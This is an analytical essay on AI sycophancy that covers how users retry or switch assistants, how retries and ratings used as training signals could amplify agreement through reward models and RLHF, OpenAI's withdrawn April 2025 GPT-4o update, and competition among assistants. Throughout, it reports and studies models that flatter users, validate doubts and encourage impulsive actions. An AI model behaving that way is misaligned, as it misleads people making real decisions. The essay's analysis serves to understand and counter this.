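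A second experiment also found that an agreeable assistant had little influence on what people did. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked participants how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The AI endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

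That supports the claim that agreement need not change behaviour, but it doesn't show that the AI informed anyone. The evidence that AI advice made no difference was also weak, so a modest effect remains possible. The study helps the other side in one respect, because the model's advice depended heavily on the conversation. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision directly to the model 20 times, it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. In conversations with participants, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Someone who started again and described her wishes differently might well get different advice.

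### Why people ask again

Suppose the woman has just read that she should keep her job and sell bread at weekends. She could reply in several ways:

- "Put the weekend plan in a table."
- "You misread me. I have savings for eighteen months, not twelve."
- "What would have to be true for resigning to make sense?"
- "You're being too negative. Try again."

The first message refines the answer, and the second corrects a mistake. The third comes from curiosity, and would make just as much sense after an answer she liked. Only the fourth rejects the advice because she dislikes it. A company that counted follow-up messages would count all four, and might conclude that its users were hard to please.

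Figures from Adobe show how such counts can mislead. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2027) analysed August 2026 logs from Adobe Express, a design tool with both a conventional search page for templates and an AI assistant. People reformulated requests at a rate of 44.4% in the assistant's chat and 33.1% on the search page. The paper argues that people on the search page try again because the results were irrelevant, while people in the chat mostly want changes to a design they have just received, such as a bluer background or a bolder font.

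The study didn't classify individual users' motives, so this is an interpretation of the totals. It is plausible for a design tool, where few people are hoping for approval of a life decision. But it doesn't show how many people who ask about careers or relationships are refining an answer and how many are rejecting it. The study also warns that retries are a poor measure of errors, because a user who gets a convincing wrong answer may have no reason to try again.

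Some people reword their questions because they don't understand the system. For *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, Okada (2024) collected conversations between a chatbot and people without technical expertise. These users struggled to work out what the system could do, and one way they coped was by rephrasing their questions. Someone who rephrases because the first answer missed the point may want the correct answer, whatever it is.

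People also retry because they distrust an answer that agrees with them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users gave the same prompt to a rival assistant to see whether it would be more critical. Others proposed ideas they knew were bad, or pretended to be someone else, to see whether ChatGPT would object. One recommended asking open questions with no hint of the preferred answer. Another switched to Grok, xAI's assistant, and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude.

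These users reworded questions and switched models, as people shopping for advice do, but they were looking for disagreement. Someone who asks again because the first answer agreed too readily has a retry ratio below 1. Enough such users could offset the shoppers in an average, which is a reason to look at individual users as well as the overall ratio.

The Reddit study can't show how common such caution is, because Noshin and colleagues searched for posts with words related to sycophancy and so mostly found people who had already noticed the problem. Using keywords, they roughly estimate that about 8% of the discussions concerned instructions for making ChatGPT less agreeable, about 10% expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and about 9% expressed serious concern. Some people found the validation helpful during a mental health crisis or after an abusive relationship.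 Those users might well keep asking until they felt supported, although the researchers don't report how often they did.

Ordinary chat logs would avoid the bias towards people who post about sycophancy. WildChat, for example, is a public collection of conversations that users of a free chatbot agreed to share. A researcher could find requests for advice in these logs, mark whether each first answer supported what the user seemed to want, and count what users did next. But users often don't say what they want, and the logs of one service don't show what they asked another. A user who accepts a refusal would look the same as one who opens a rival assistant, because both conversations end there.

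### How often people check

Many people may not look beyond the first answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of these participants, 82 consulted a source other than AI for all six questions, 54 did so for only some, and 63 never did.

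Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answer. Checking depended mainly on the person, and those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. This means little shopping for agreement could have occurred. Someone who checks every answer has a retry ratio of 1 and so isn't shopping, and neither is someone who never checks. Only the 54 people who checked some answers but not others could have been selective about when to consult other sources.

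But the participants had no reason to hope for a particular answer to questions such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. They also earned a small bonus for each question, had a web search button next to the chatbot and knew that an extension was recording the pages they visited, which probably encouraged checking. Someone who never checks a fact might behave differently if advised to give up a plan she has had for ten years.

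The study gives some support to the idea that asking another assistant helps. People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, while visits to ordinary websites made no clear difference. When Yazan and colleagues separated the questions by whether the chatbot had been right, the link between consulting more AI sources and accuracy was clear only for questions it had answered correctly. Consulting another AI source seems to have helped people keep a correct answer more than it helped them notice that an answer was wrong. Participants also chose whether to consult other sources, so the more accurate participants may have been more careful to begin with.

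If few people ask again, the husband has less reason to worry about hidden refusals, but few people get the benefit of a second opinion. Low rates of asking again therefore support the claim that shopping for agreement is uncommon, but weaken the claim that retries inform many people.

### How far the main experiment applies to shopping

Conlon and Schwardmann measured how a single conversation affects the person having it. Participants could object to the assistant's answers, which is one way of retrying, and sent between four and five messages per chat on average. They could not start a new chat about the same decision or take it to a different assistant.

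That restriction matters because the conversations differed. When the assistant gave more arguments for a participant's side, the chat did less to bring participants' choices closer together. Someone who had three chats and listened only to the most supportive one might end up with advice much like the more sycophantic assistant's. If so, she would lose the benefit of the ordinary assistant and become more confident in her original plan, even if her choice stayed the same. This is an inference, since nobody in the experiment had three chats to choose from.

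The decisions were also minor. A participant might have started leaning one way on a $3 payment only a minute earlier, and would lose little by changing their mind. The woman has told friends about her bakery and imagined the shop, so she may take advice against it as a judgement on her. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects on decisions tied to people's identity. People may also be more willing to retry when they care more about the answer. If so, an experiment with small stakes would understate both problems.

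Moving away from an initial leaning isn't always an improvement either. When there was a correct answer, people benefited because they made fewer errors. For decisions without one, the narrowing shows only that the advice affected what people chose. A cautious person who takes more risk after a chat may have corrected an oversight, or may have chosen something that suits her less well.

A minority could also have become entrenched without this showing in the average. The gap would still narrow if most people moved away from their leanings and a few moved towards them. The husband wants to know how his wife used the assistant, and he can learn little about that from an average over 1,510 strangers.

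### The missing experiment

An experiment that randomised whether the first answer agreed with the user, then let people retry as they liked, would help settle the disagreement. Researchers could recruit people facing a decision they care about, such as whether to take a job in another city. Each person would write down which option they favoured, and how strongly, before any chat.

The researchers would then randomly choose whether the first answer supported or opposed that option. They could sample a model repeatedly until they had one answer of each kind, as Yazan and colleagues did to get right and wrong answers to the same question. If the model always gave the same recommendation, they could instruct it to argue the other side. Independent raters would need to confirm that the two answers were equally clear and well argued. Otherwise, people might retry after disagreement only because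 the disagreeing answers were worse.

Participants could then retry in any of the four ways, or stop. With their consent, a browser extension would record attempts on other services. The researchers could calculate the retry ratio directly. If 30% of people retried after disagreement and 10% after agreement, about 60 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true rates were 15% and 10%, the researchers would need nearly 700 per group for the same chance.

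Some of those retries would be requests for a second opinion, so the experiment would also need to follow people after the first retry. If the later answers also supported or opposed the plan at random, the researchers could see whether people were more likely to stop after a supportive answer. Each participant could then summarise the advice for someone affected by the decision. Comparing the summaries with the recorded answers would show how often people left out the answers that opposed the plan.

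It would also help to include people with no preference, perhaps by asking them to advise a stranger on the same decision. If they retried after an answer against the move as often as people who wanted to move, something about those answers would be causing the retries, not a wish for agreement. The experiment could not cover the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to stop taking a medicine, because a randomly chosen endorsement could do serious harm.

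The results would give the husband a better basis for his discount. Suppose 30% of people retried after an answer that disagreed with them and 10% after one that agreed. Assuming that nobody retries only after agreement, the extra 20 people in every 100 would have retried because of the disagreement. If all 20 were willing to ask up to five times and report only a "yes", while everyone else reported a single answer, an endorsement from someone he knew nothing else about would put the plan at 67% instead of 73%. If those 20 also told him about each "no", he could weigh every answer himself and would need no discount.

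## What retries and kept answers teach a model

The woman's retries could also affect people who never hear about her bakery. If the company behind the assistant trains it on users' chats, the company can label the answer she rejected as worse and the one she kept as better. Enough examples like hers could teach the assistant to endorse plans on the first try. If another husband then asked his wife how many times she tried, she could truthfully say once, and he could still be misled.

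### From a click to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how feedback changes ChatGPT during reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely.

People can't rate every response by hand, so developers commonly train a reward model, which is a second model that scores answers. They train it on preference data, meaning records of which of two or more answers people favoured. A widely used method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score r and assumes that

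P(people favour A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The odds that people favour A over B are then exp(r_A − r_B), so the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of those odds. If people favour A three times as often as B, A's score is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. If they choose each answer half the time, the scores are equal.

A regenerated answer suits this method because the company has two answers to the same prompt and a user who wanted another after seeing the first. It could label the second answer as better and train on the pair. *WildFeedback* (2024) describes a similar method for typed complaints. The answer that drew the complaint becomes the worse one in a pair, and GPT-4 summarises what the user seems to prefer and writes the better one to match. If the woman had typed "You're being too negative", GPT-4 might have concluded that she prefers encouragement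 and written an encouraging answer as the "better" one.

Other kinds of retry produce pairs of answers that are harder to compare. If the woman rewords her question, the two answers respond to different prompts. If she opens a rival assistant, neither company sees both answers.

### What OpenAI says it collects

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training. OpenAI trains on business customers' data only if they choose to share it.

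OpenAI confirms that it has turned thumbs ratings into a reward signal. It also tests new models on a small number of users and compares ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and "usage patterns". Those patterns could include regenerated answers, but OpenAI doesn't mention regeneration in its account, and it describes usage patterns as a way to check a finished model. It also doesn't say how much weight any signal gets in training.

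In *The Reroll Button as a Product Decision*, a blog post on software design, Pan warns that a company that treats "rejected, then kept" as a preference will teach its model to skip the honest answer. Pan says OpenAI's account named this exact dynamic, but OpenAI was describing thumbs ratings. We don't know whether OpenAI trains on regenerations, but we can calculate what would happen if a company did.

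### How the retry ratio becomes a reward

Suppose a company labels every regenerated answer as better than the one before it. A pair can teach the reward model about agreement only if one answer endorses the user's plan and the other doesn't. Let e be the endorsement rate, and assume that a new answer has the same chance of endorsing the plan as the old one had. The agreeing answer gets the better label when the first answer disagrees, the user retries and the new answer agrees. The disagreeing answer gets it when the same thing happens the other way round:

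agreement wins: (1 − e) × P(retry | the answer disagrees) × e

agreement loses: e × P(retry | the answer agrees) × (1 − e)

Dividing the agreeing answer's chance of winning by its chance of losing cancels e and 1 − e, so the odds in its favour equal the retry ratio. The reward gap is the logarithm of that ratio. The odds are the same whether the assistant endorses 10% of plans or 90%. If the retry ratio is 1, the gap is zero, and the reward model learns nothing about agreement, however many retries there are.

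A small group of users can raise the retry ratio. Suppose users retry 10% of answers, except that 5% of users retry half of the answers that disagree with them. The overall chance of a retry after disagreement is then 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 12%, so the retry ratio is 1.2.

If 10,000 users ask and the endorsement rate is 40%, 4,000 get a "yes" first. Of these, 400 retry and 240 then get a "no". Of the 6,000 who get a "no" first, 720 retry and 288 then get a "yes". The "yes" is the kept answer in 288 of these 528 pairs, or about 55%. This counts only first retries. If the 5% kept retrying at the same rates, they would supply more of the pairs and the ratio would be nearer 1.27.

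The reward model would therefore score agreeing answers higher by ln 1.2, or about 0.18. That looks harmless, but the next step can magnify it. Developers usually train the assistant to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. They maximise

average reward − w × KL(new model, old model)

where KL is a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and w is the penalty weight. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the exact solution, each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(r / w), and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. If answers differ in reward only by whether they agree with the user, this becomes

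new odds of endorsement = old odds × (retry ratio)^(1/w)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the factor is 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2. This raises an endorsement rate of 40% (odds of 0.67 to 1) to about 80% (odds of 4.1 to 1).

| Penalty weight | Factor applied to the odds | Endorsement rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 80% |
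| 0.05 | 38 | 96% |

Training can turn 55% in the data into 80% in the assistant's answers because the assistant gets more reward for giving the favoured kind of answer nearly every time than for matching the data. Only the penalty keeps it from going that far.

The company might even see the change as an improvement, because with these numbers the share of first answers that users retry would fall from 11.2% to 10.4% as fewer answers disagreed with users. If the company then collected new retries and trained the new model further, the same ratio of 1.2 would raise the endorsement rate from 80% to 96%.

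### What the calculation leaves out

A reward model can learn from retries to favor the answer each user wants only if the prompt indicates which answer that is. If the woman writes that she has wanted a bakery for ten years, the prompt indicates that she hopes to be told to resign. If she lists her savings and asks neutrally whether to resign, her retry can teach the model at most that people in general like being told to resign, or to stay.

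The assistant's verdict must also vary between tries, or regenerating never produces a pair of answers that differ in how far they agree with the user. In the repetition studies, most prompts led to the same conclusion each time, so such pairs may be a small part of the data. Shapira and colleagues show that the amplification nearly disappears on a prompt where the model is already confident of its answer. But a reward model could still learn to score agreement higher from plans where the verdict varies, and then do the same on plans where the verdict would otherwise vary less.

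When people type an objection, the new answer no longer has the same chance of endorsing the plan, and the bias gets worse. Suppose an objection raises the endorsement rate from 40% to 60%, while people who retry after a "yes" just press the button. The odds that the endorsing answer is preferred are then the retry ratio multiplied by 60/40. A retry ratio of 1.2 gives odds of 1.8, so the endorsing answer is preferred in about 64% of the pairs.

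The calculation also assumes that agreeing and disagreeing answers are equally good. If the disagreeing ones are worse, the reward model learns something useful from retries. Requests for a different format or level of detail don't necessarily push the ratio away from 1, but they fill the data with pairs unrelated to agreement.

The 80% figure is the most open to doubt, because it depends on the assumptions that no other signal affects training and that training reaches the exact solution. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models learn from limited data and that real training only approximates this solution. The penalty weight of 0.1 is at least a setting that people use. Kongsilp (2026) used it in *Learning through Discernment* for a method that trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

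### Whether people's choices already favour agreement

Retries and kept answers can be compared with the preference data that companies ordinarily collect from paid raters and volunteers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices that Anthropic published. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that people favoured an answer.

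Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the top one. People also favoured truthful answers. The effects were modest, with no feature adding or removing more than about 6 percentage points from the chance that an answer was preferred. The invented retry ratio of 1.2 changes that chance by about 5 points, which would put retries near the top of the range that Sharma and colleagues found.

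Unlike that study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the user deserved agreement. The researchers, mainly at Meta, had a language model judge whether each claim a user made was valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, and how far each answer went along with it. The model's verdicts matched those of human experts about 92% of the time. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it endorsed, or failed to challenge, something that needed correcting.

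They applied this to three collections. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, people in five countries compared four answers at a time. The favoured answer was more often the more agreeable one in all three, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, although ties were the most common result. Leaving out the ties gives odds that we can compare with a retry ratio:

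| Collection | Odds that people favoured the more agreeable answer | Odds that people favoured the answer with inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 to 24.9, or 1.4 | 8.8 to 6.4, or 1.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 to 19.8, or 1.4 | 10.9 to 8.8, or 1.2 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 to 14.3, or 1.1 | 6.6 to 6.5, or 1.0 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that human feedback teaches flattery. Few pairs of answers differed in inappropriate agreement, and the preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the preference gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. People also tended to reject answers that wrongly contradicted them, which is a sensible preference for a model to learn.

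The exceptions are cases closer to personal advice. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Users who signal that they don't want to hear disagreement seem likely to retry after a "no". On contested claims, such users were associated with gaps of nearly 20 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

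Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is likely to share any mistake in it. Retries could therefore be worse than other preference data, since every retry comes from the person who wrote the prompt. The comparison between Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF gives the conjecture mixed support. The voters who had written their own questions showed the larger preference on invalid moral claims but the smaller one overall, and the two collections differ in many other ways.

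### What training does with the bias

If the idealised formula described real training, odds of 1.4 with a penalty weight of 0.1 would raise an endorsement rate of 40% to above 95%. Anthropic trained the reward model for Claude 2, an assistant from 2023, partly on the HH-RLHF data, and nothing so extreme happened. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when they drew up to 32 answers from an earlier model and used the same reward model to select the best, two of the forms they measured became less common. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it.

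That reward model scored persuasive sycophantic answers to a user's misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower almost half the time. An honest refusal to endorse the bakery may therefore need to be well argued to earn a good score.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's bias predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls when answers are selected by its scores. They wrote prompts containing a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers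 grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a reward change a model during training, but the reward came from an automated judge, not human choices. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because such a judge was likely to confuse them with agreement. For each value, they trained two copies of a small model, rewarding one for expressing the value and the other for expressing its opposite. Under one automatically written set of criteria, the judge was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the copies rewarded for the values and 36.9% in those rewarded for the opposites. The difference had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to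 3 points, so training amplified the bias, but much more slowly than the idealised formula suggests. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has described how user feedback may have helped to make an updated version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, more sycophantic. The updated model, whose rollout finished on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

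OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

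The tests before launch used the same kind of evidence as the training, users' approval, which can't reveal a problem if approval is part of its cause. Users in the small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

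The episode shows that a company can add a feedback signal that looks useful and end up with a model it has to withdraw. It is less clear how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI didn't report training the same model without the ratings. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

Memory alone can have a sizeable effect on how often an assistant agrees. In a third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. So if an assistant becomes more agreeable as it stores more about the woman, we can't infer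 that it learned this from other people's retries.

### Learning from what users type next

Some newer methods learn from the user's next message instead of from ratings and reward models. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show a model the original request together with the user's follow-up, then compute how likely the model would be to write each word of its first answer. Training reinforces the words that the follow-up made more likely and discourages those it made less likely. When a user complains "I said YES or NO only", the method penalises the extra words.

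Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations, and the models' scores for following instructions improved. None of their benchmarks tested whether a model gives in to a user who is wrong. They show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises what the particular user wants. That is the right goal when she wants a shorter answer, but if she wants permission to resign, replying "You're being too negative" would make the model's cautious words less likely. Clicking regenerate sends no message, so the method would learn nothing from it.

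*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes such feedback in its title as "noisy as a learning signal". The study scores new answers against the original request alone and against the request plus the user's feedback. Including the feedback should give a fairer score when the request left out a detail, but in the bakery example it could raise an answer's score for dropping its warning.

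Kongsilp simulated small assistants to examine what happens when a model keeps learning from reactions that are wrong. The assistants worked by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In a shopping task, a rejected attempt could get one retry, and a successful retry produced a preference pair. One version of the judge counted polite resignation as approval, and three of the five assistants trained with it collapsed.

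In a customer-service task, the judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of what the assistant learned from was failed work that customers had thanked it for because they couldn't see whether it had done what they asked. The users were simulated, the models were very small, and the experiment didn't measure sycophancy. But the explanation also applies to advice, because a reaction can't contain information the user didn't have. The woman can know that she liked an answer without knowing whether resigning is a good idea.

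### Discarding, outweighing and rebalancing

Kleine Buening and colleagues write that developers typically discard what users reveal in later messages, and they may discard regenerations too. If so, the effect calculated above is zero. A provider could get most of the same information by showing some users two answers side by side, which would also include people who weren't dissatisfied enough to retry. Those users might still choose the answer that agrees with them.

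Expert labels could also outweigh retries. Suppose retries supply one in ten of the pairs that differ in agreement, and experts with no preference label the rest. The agreeing answer then wins 50.5% of these pairs, and the idealised training raises the endorsement rate from 40% to 44% instead of 80%. If the experts favour the disagreeing answer just 51% of the time, the rate falls from 40% to 36%. A modest amount of careful labelling can therefore cancel the bias, provided the company keeps giving it enough weight. OpenAI thinks it failed to do this in its April update.

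A company could also balance the pairs. In the example with 10,000 users, it would count each of the 288 pairs in which the agreeing answer won as 0.83 of a pair, so that together they weighed the same as the 240 in which it lost. Retries could still teach the reward model about length or clarity, but they would no longer favour agreement overall. Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward itself, by subtracting the smallest penalty for agreeing answers that keeps training from increasing agreement. In the example, that penalty is the original gap of 0.18, which would bring the endorsement rate back to 40%. They haven't tested this exact correction in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

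Both corrections need software that can recognise agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a plan by what it leaves out. Strong training pressure may also produce forms of agreement that the software misses. The harder problem is deciding which agreement to remove. Shapira and colleagues apply their penalty only where the user's belief is false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking and reweighting data separately for valid and invalid claims, but acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to advice, taste or values, which have no reference answer. Balancing all the pairs anyway would remove the signal from users who retried because the assistant had been wrong to discourage them.

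Asking people why they retried would help a little. Pan suggests a few optional buttons, such as "too long", "wrong topic" and "factually off". A company could then keep the retries about length and set aside those without a stated reason. But someone who disliked the advice might sincerely choose "factually off".

Statistical correction has a similar limit. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) deals with signals such as copying an answer, which happens only if the user likes the answer and bothers to act. It treats liking and acting separately, so that an uncopied answer doesn't automatically count as a bad one. The same reasoning could stop a company from assuming that everyone who didn't retry was satisfied. But it would recover what users prefer, so if some of them prefer to hear "yes", even a perfect correction would reproduce that preference.

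### What a provider would have to publish

A provider could start by disclosing whether it trains on regenerations, edits and objections, and how it labels the resulting pairs of answers. If it discards all of them, they can't be teaching its models to agree with users. If it uses any, it would need to publish how often people retry after answers that agree with them and after answers that don't, preferably with advice separated from coding and factual questions. It would also need to publish how often the agreeing answer is labelled as preferred in the pairs that remain after filtering, and how much weight those pairs get relative to expert labels.

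Even these figures would leave the amplification uncertain, because the penalty weight and the other reward signals interact. The provider could measure the result by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether the data include retries, then asking both for advice on the same plans. With one answer from each version on each of about 2,400 plans, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the endorsement rate from 40% to 44%. It would have to repeat the training a few times, since two runs can differ by chance. It would also need independent experts to identify clearly bad plans, because a rise confined to good plans would mean the retries had improved the advice.

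## Whether competition among assistants rewards agreement

A company that discards every retry could still have a commercial reason to make its assistant agreeable. If the woman with the bakery plan keeps using whichever assistant backed her, its maker wins her business from the makers of more cautious assistants. Those rivals might respond by making their assistants more agreeable too. Or they might do better by giving accurate advice, if people eventually notice whose advice turned out badly. Economists studied a similar problem for newspapers twenty years ago, and their answers depended on what they assumed about readers.

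### Two theories of slanted news

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to suit them. A simple formula shows why competition might not help. Suppose the evidence gives the bakery a 40% chance of surviving, while the woman hopes for 80%. She dislikes both inaccuracy and contradiction, and each bothers her in proportion to the square of the gap. If an adviser tells her r%, her total annoyance is

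a(r − 40)² + c(r − 80)²

where a is the weight she gives to accuracy and c the weight she gives to hearing what she hopes. The annoyance is smallest at r = (40a + 80c) / (a + c). If she cares three times as much about accuracy, that comes to 50%. A rival that told her 40% would annoy her more, so it can't win her custom by being accurate. It can only charge less.

Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that when readers share a belief about a topic, competition lowers the price of newspapers, but every newspaper slants the same way. Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006) quotes them as writing that competition "does not reduce, and may even exaggerate, media bias". When readers disagree, as they do about politics, newspapers divide up the readership and slant towards the extremes. Because those slants differ, someone who read every paper could put together an unbiased picture.

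That remedy may not carry over to AI advice. A left-wing reader can buy a right-wing paper and find a story written for somebody else, but an assistant writes each answer for the person asking. If several assistants all lean towards whatever the user seems to want, the woman gets the same slant from each, and reading all their answers won't cancel it. Her case is closer to the one in which readers share a belief, because most people who ask about a cherished plan want to hear that it is good.

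In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) find that news sources can have a reason to slant their reports even when readers want only the truth. Readers can't observe how good a source is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. Suppose the woman is 80% sure that her plan is good. She thinks an unfamiliar assistant is equally likely to be excellent, meaning always right, or useless, meaning right half the time by luck. She therefore expects an excellent assistant to endorse the plan with 80% probability and a useless one with 50%. An endorsement raises her estimate of the chance that the assistant is excellent from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%, and a refusal to endorse lowers it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%.

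Although she isn't looking for flattery here, a company that wants her to think well of its assistant does better by agreeing with her. That can change if she eventually finds out whether the plan was good. An assistant that was right then rises to 67% in her estimation and one that was wrong falls to zero, whatever she believed at the start. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, slant shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth, and competition helps because rival outlets can expose one another's errors. A rival assistant can contradict the first one's advice about the bakery, but that only gives her another opinion on whether the bakery will survive.

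### When the biases of rival assistants cancel

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful theory. They ask when a user could do as well with several biased assistants as with one that shared her goals exactly. Their example is a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company has a model in the market, the favouritism cancels out, and the average of the companies' goals is the doctor's own.

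The general condition is that some weighted mixture of the providers' goals comes close to the user's:

|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u(a, y) is how good action a is for the user if the state of the world is y, and U_i(a, y) is how good it is for provider i. The weights w_i can't be negative, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error allowed. No single provider has to share the user's goals.

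The argument then uses the definition of a Nash equilibrium, in which no provider can gain by changing its own assistant while the others keep theirs. So no provider can gain by switching to an assistant that informs the user as well as possible, which gives one inequality per provider. Adding these up using the weights combines the providers' interests into something close to the user's. Collina and colleagues conclude that the user is at most 2ε + δ worse off than with the informative assistant, where δ measures how much the outcome depends on which provider switches.

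They prove three versions, which differ in what the user must do. The first assumes that she consults every assistant, understands how each behaves and makes the best possible use of them, and that a perfectly aligned assistant could have led her to her best action. In the second, she is less calculating. She reports her beliefs honestly as the conversation goes on and usually picks the option that looks best. The guarantee of a near-perfect result then requires some overlap between her information and the assistants'. In the third, she tests all the assistants, works out how much each would benefit her on average, and uses only the best one. This version needs no assumption about who knows what, and it resembles a company signing a contract with one provider after a trial.

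Collina and colleagues also checked whether the mixture condition is plausible. They had a model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood in for a human's views, then under 100 rewordings of that prompt. A weighted mixture of the reworded versions matched the original much better than any single version did. They found the same with film ratings and real opinion poll answers. The result makes sense for companies that try to serve the user but err in different directions, because random errors around a target tend to average out.

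A bias that every company shares would not average out. Suppose each provider values the user's benefit plus an amount b for agreeing with her, because agreement keeps customers. If the values of b are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, no weighted average of them is below 0.1, so the guarantee is roughly as good as what the least flattering provider would offer alone. A provider with a reason to discourage people, such as a fear of lawsuits, might have a b of −0.1, which would cancel the 0.1 if the two were weighted equally. Since all 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann compared leaned towards the user's side, agreement looks more like a shared bias than the drug companies' favouritism does.

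The theory also assumes that the user judges assistants by how well her decisions turn out. If she instead tests three assistants for a month and keeps the one whose advice she enjoyed most, the competition rewards enjoyable advice.

### Two assistants and a leaving rate

The effect of users' choices on market share is easy to calculate in an example with invented numbers. Two assistants compete for the same users. The candid one endorses 40% of the plans people describe, and the agreeable one endorses 70%. Each time an assistant disagrees with a user, there is a 2% chance that she switches to the other one.

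The candid assistant disagrees 60% of the time, so it loses 0.60 × 2% = 1.2% of its users per question. The agreeable one loses 0.30 × 2% = 0.6%. The shares stop changing when the same number of people move each way:

candid share × 1.2% = agreeable share × 0.6%

The agreeable assistant therefore ends up with two-thirds of the users, although 98% of disagreements cost neither company anything.

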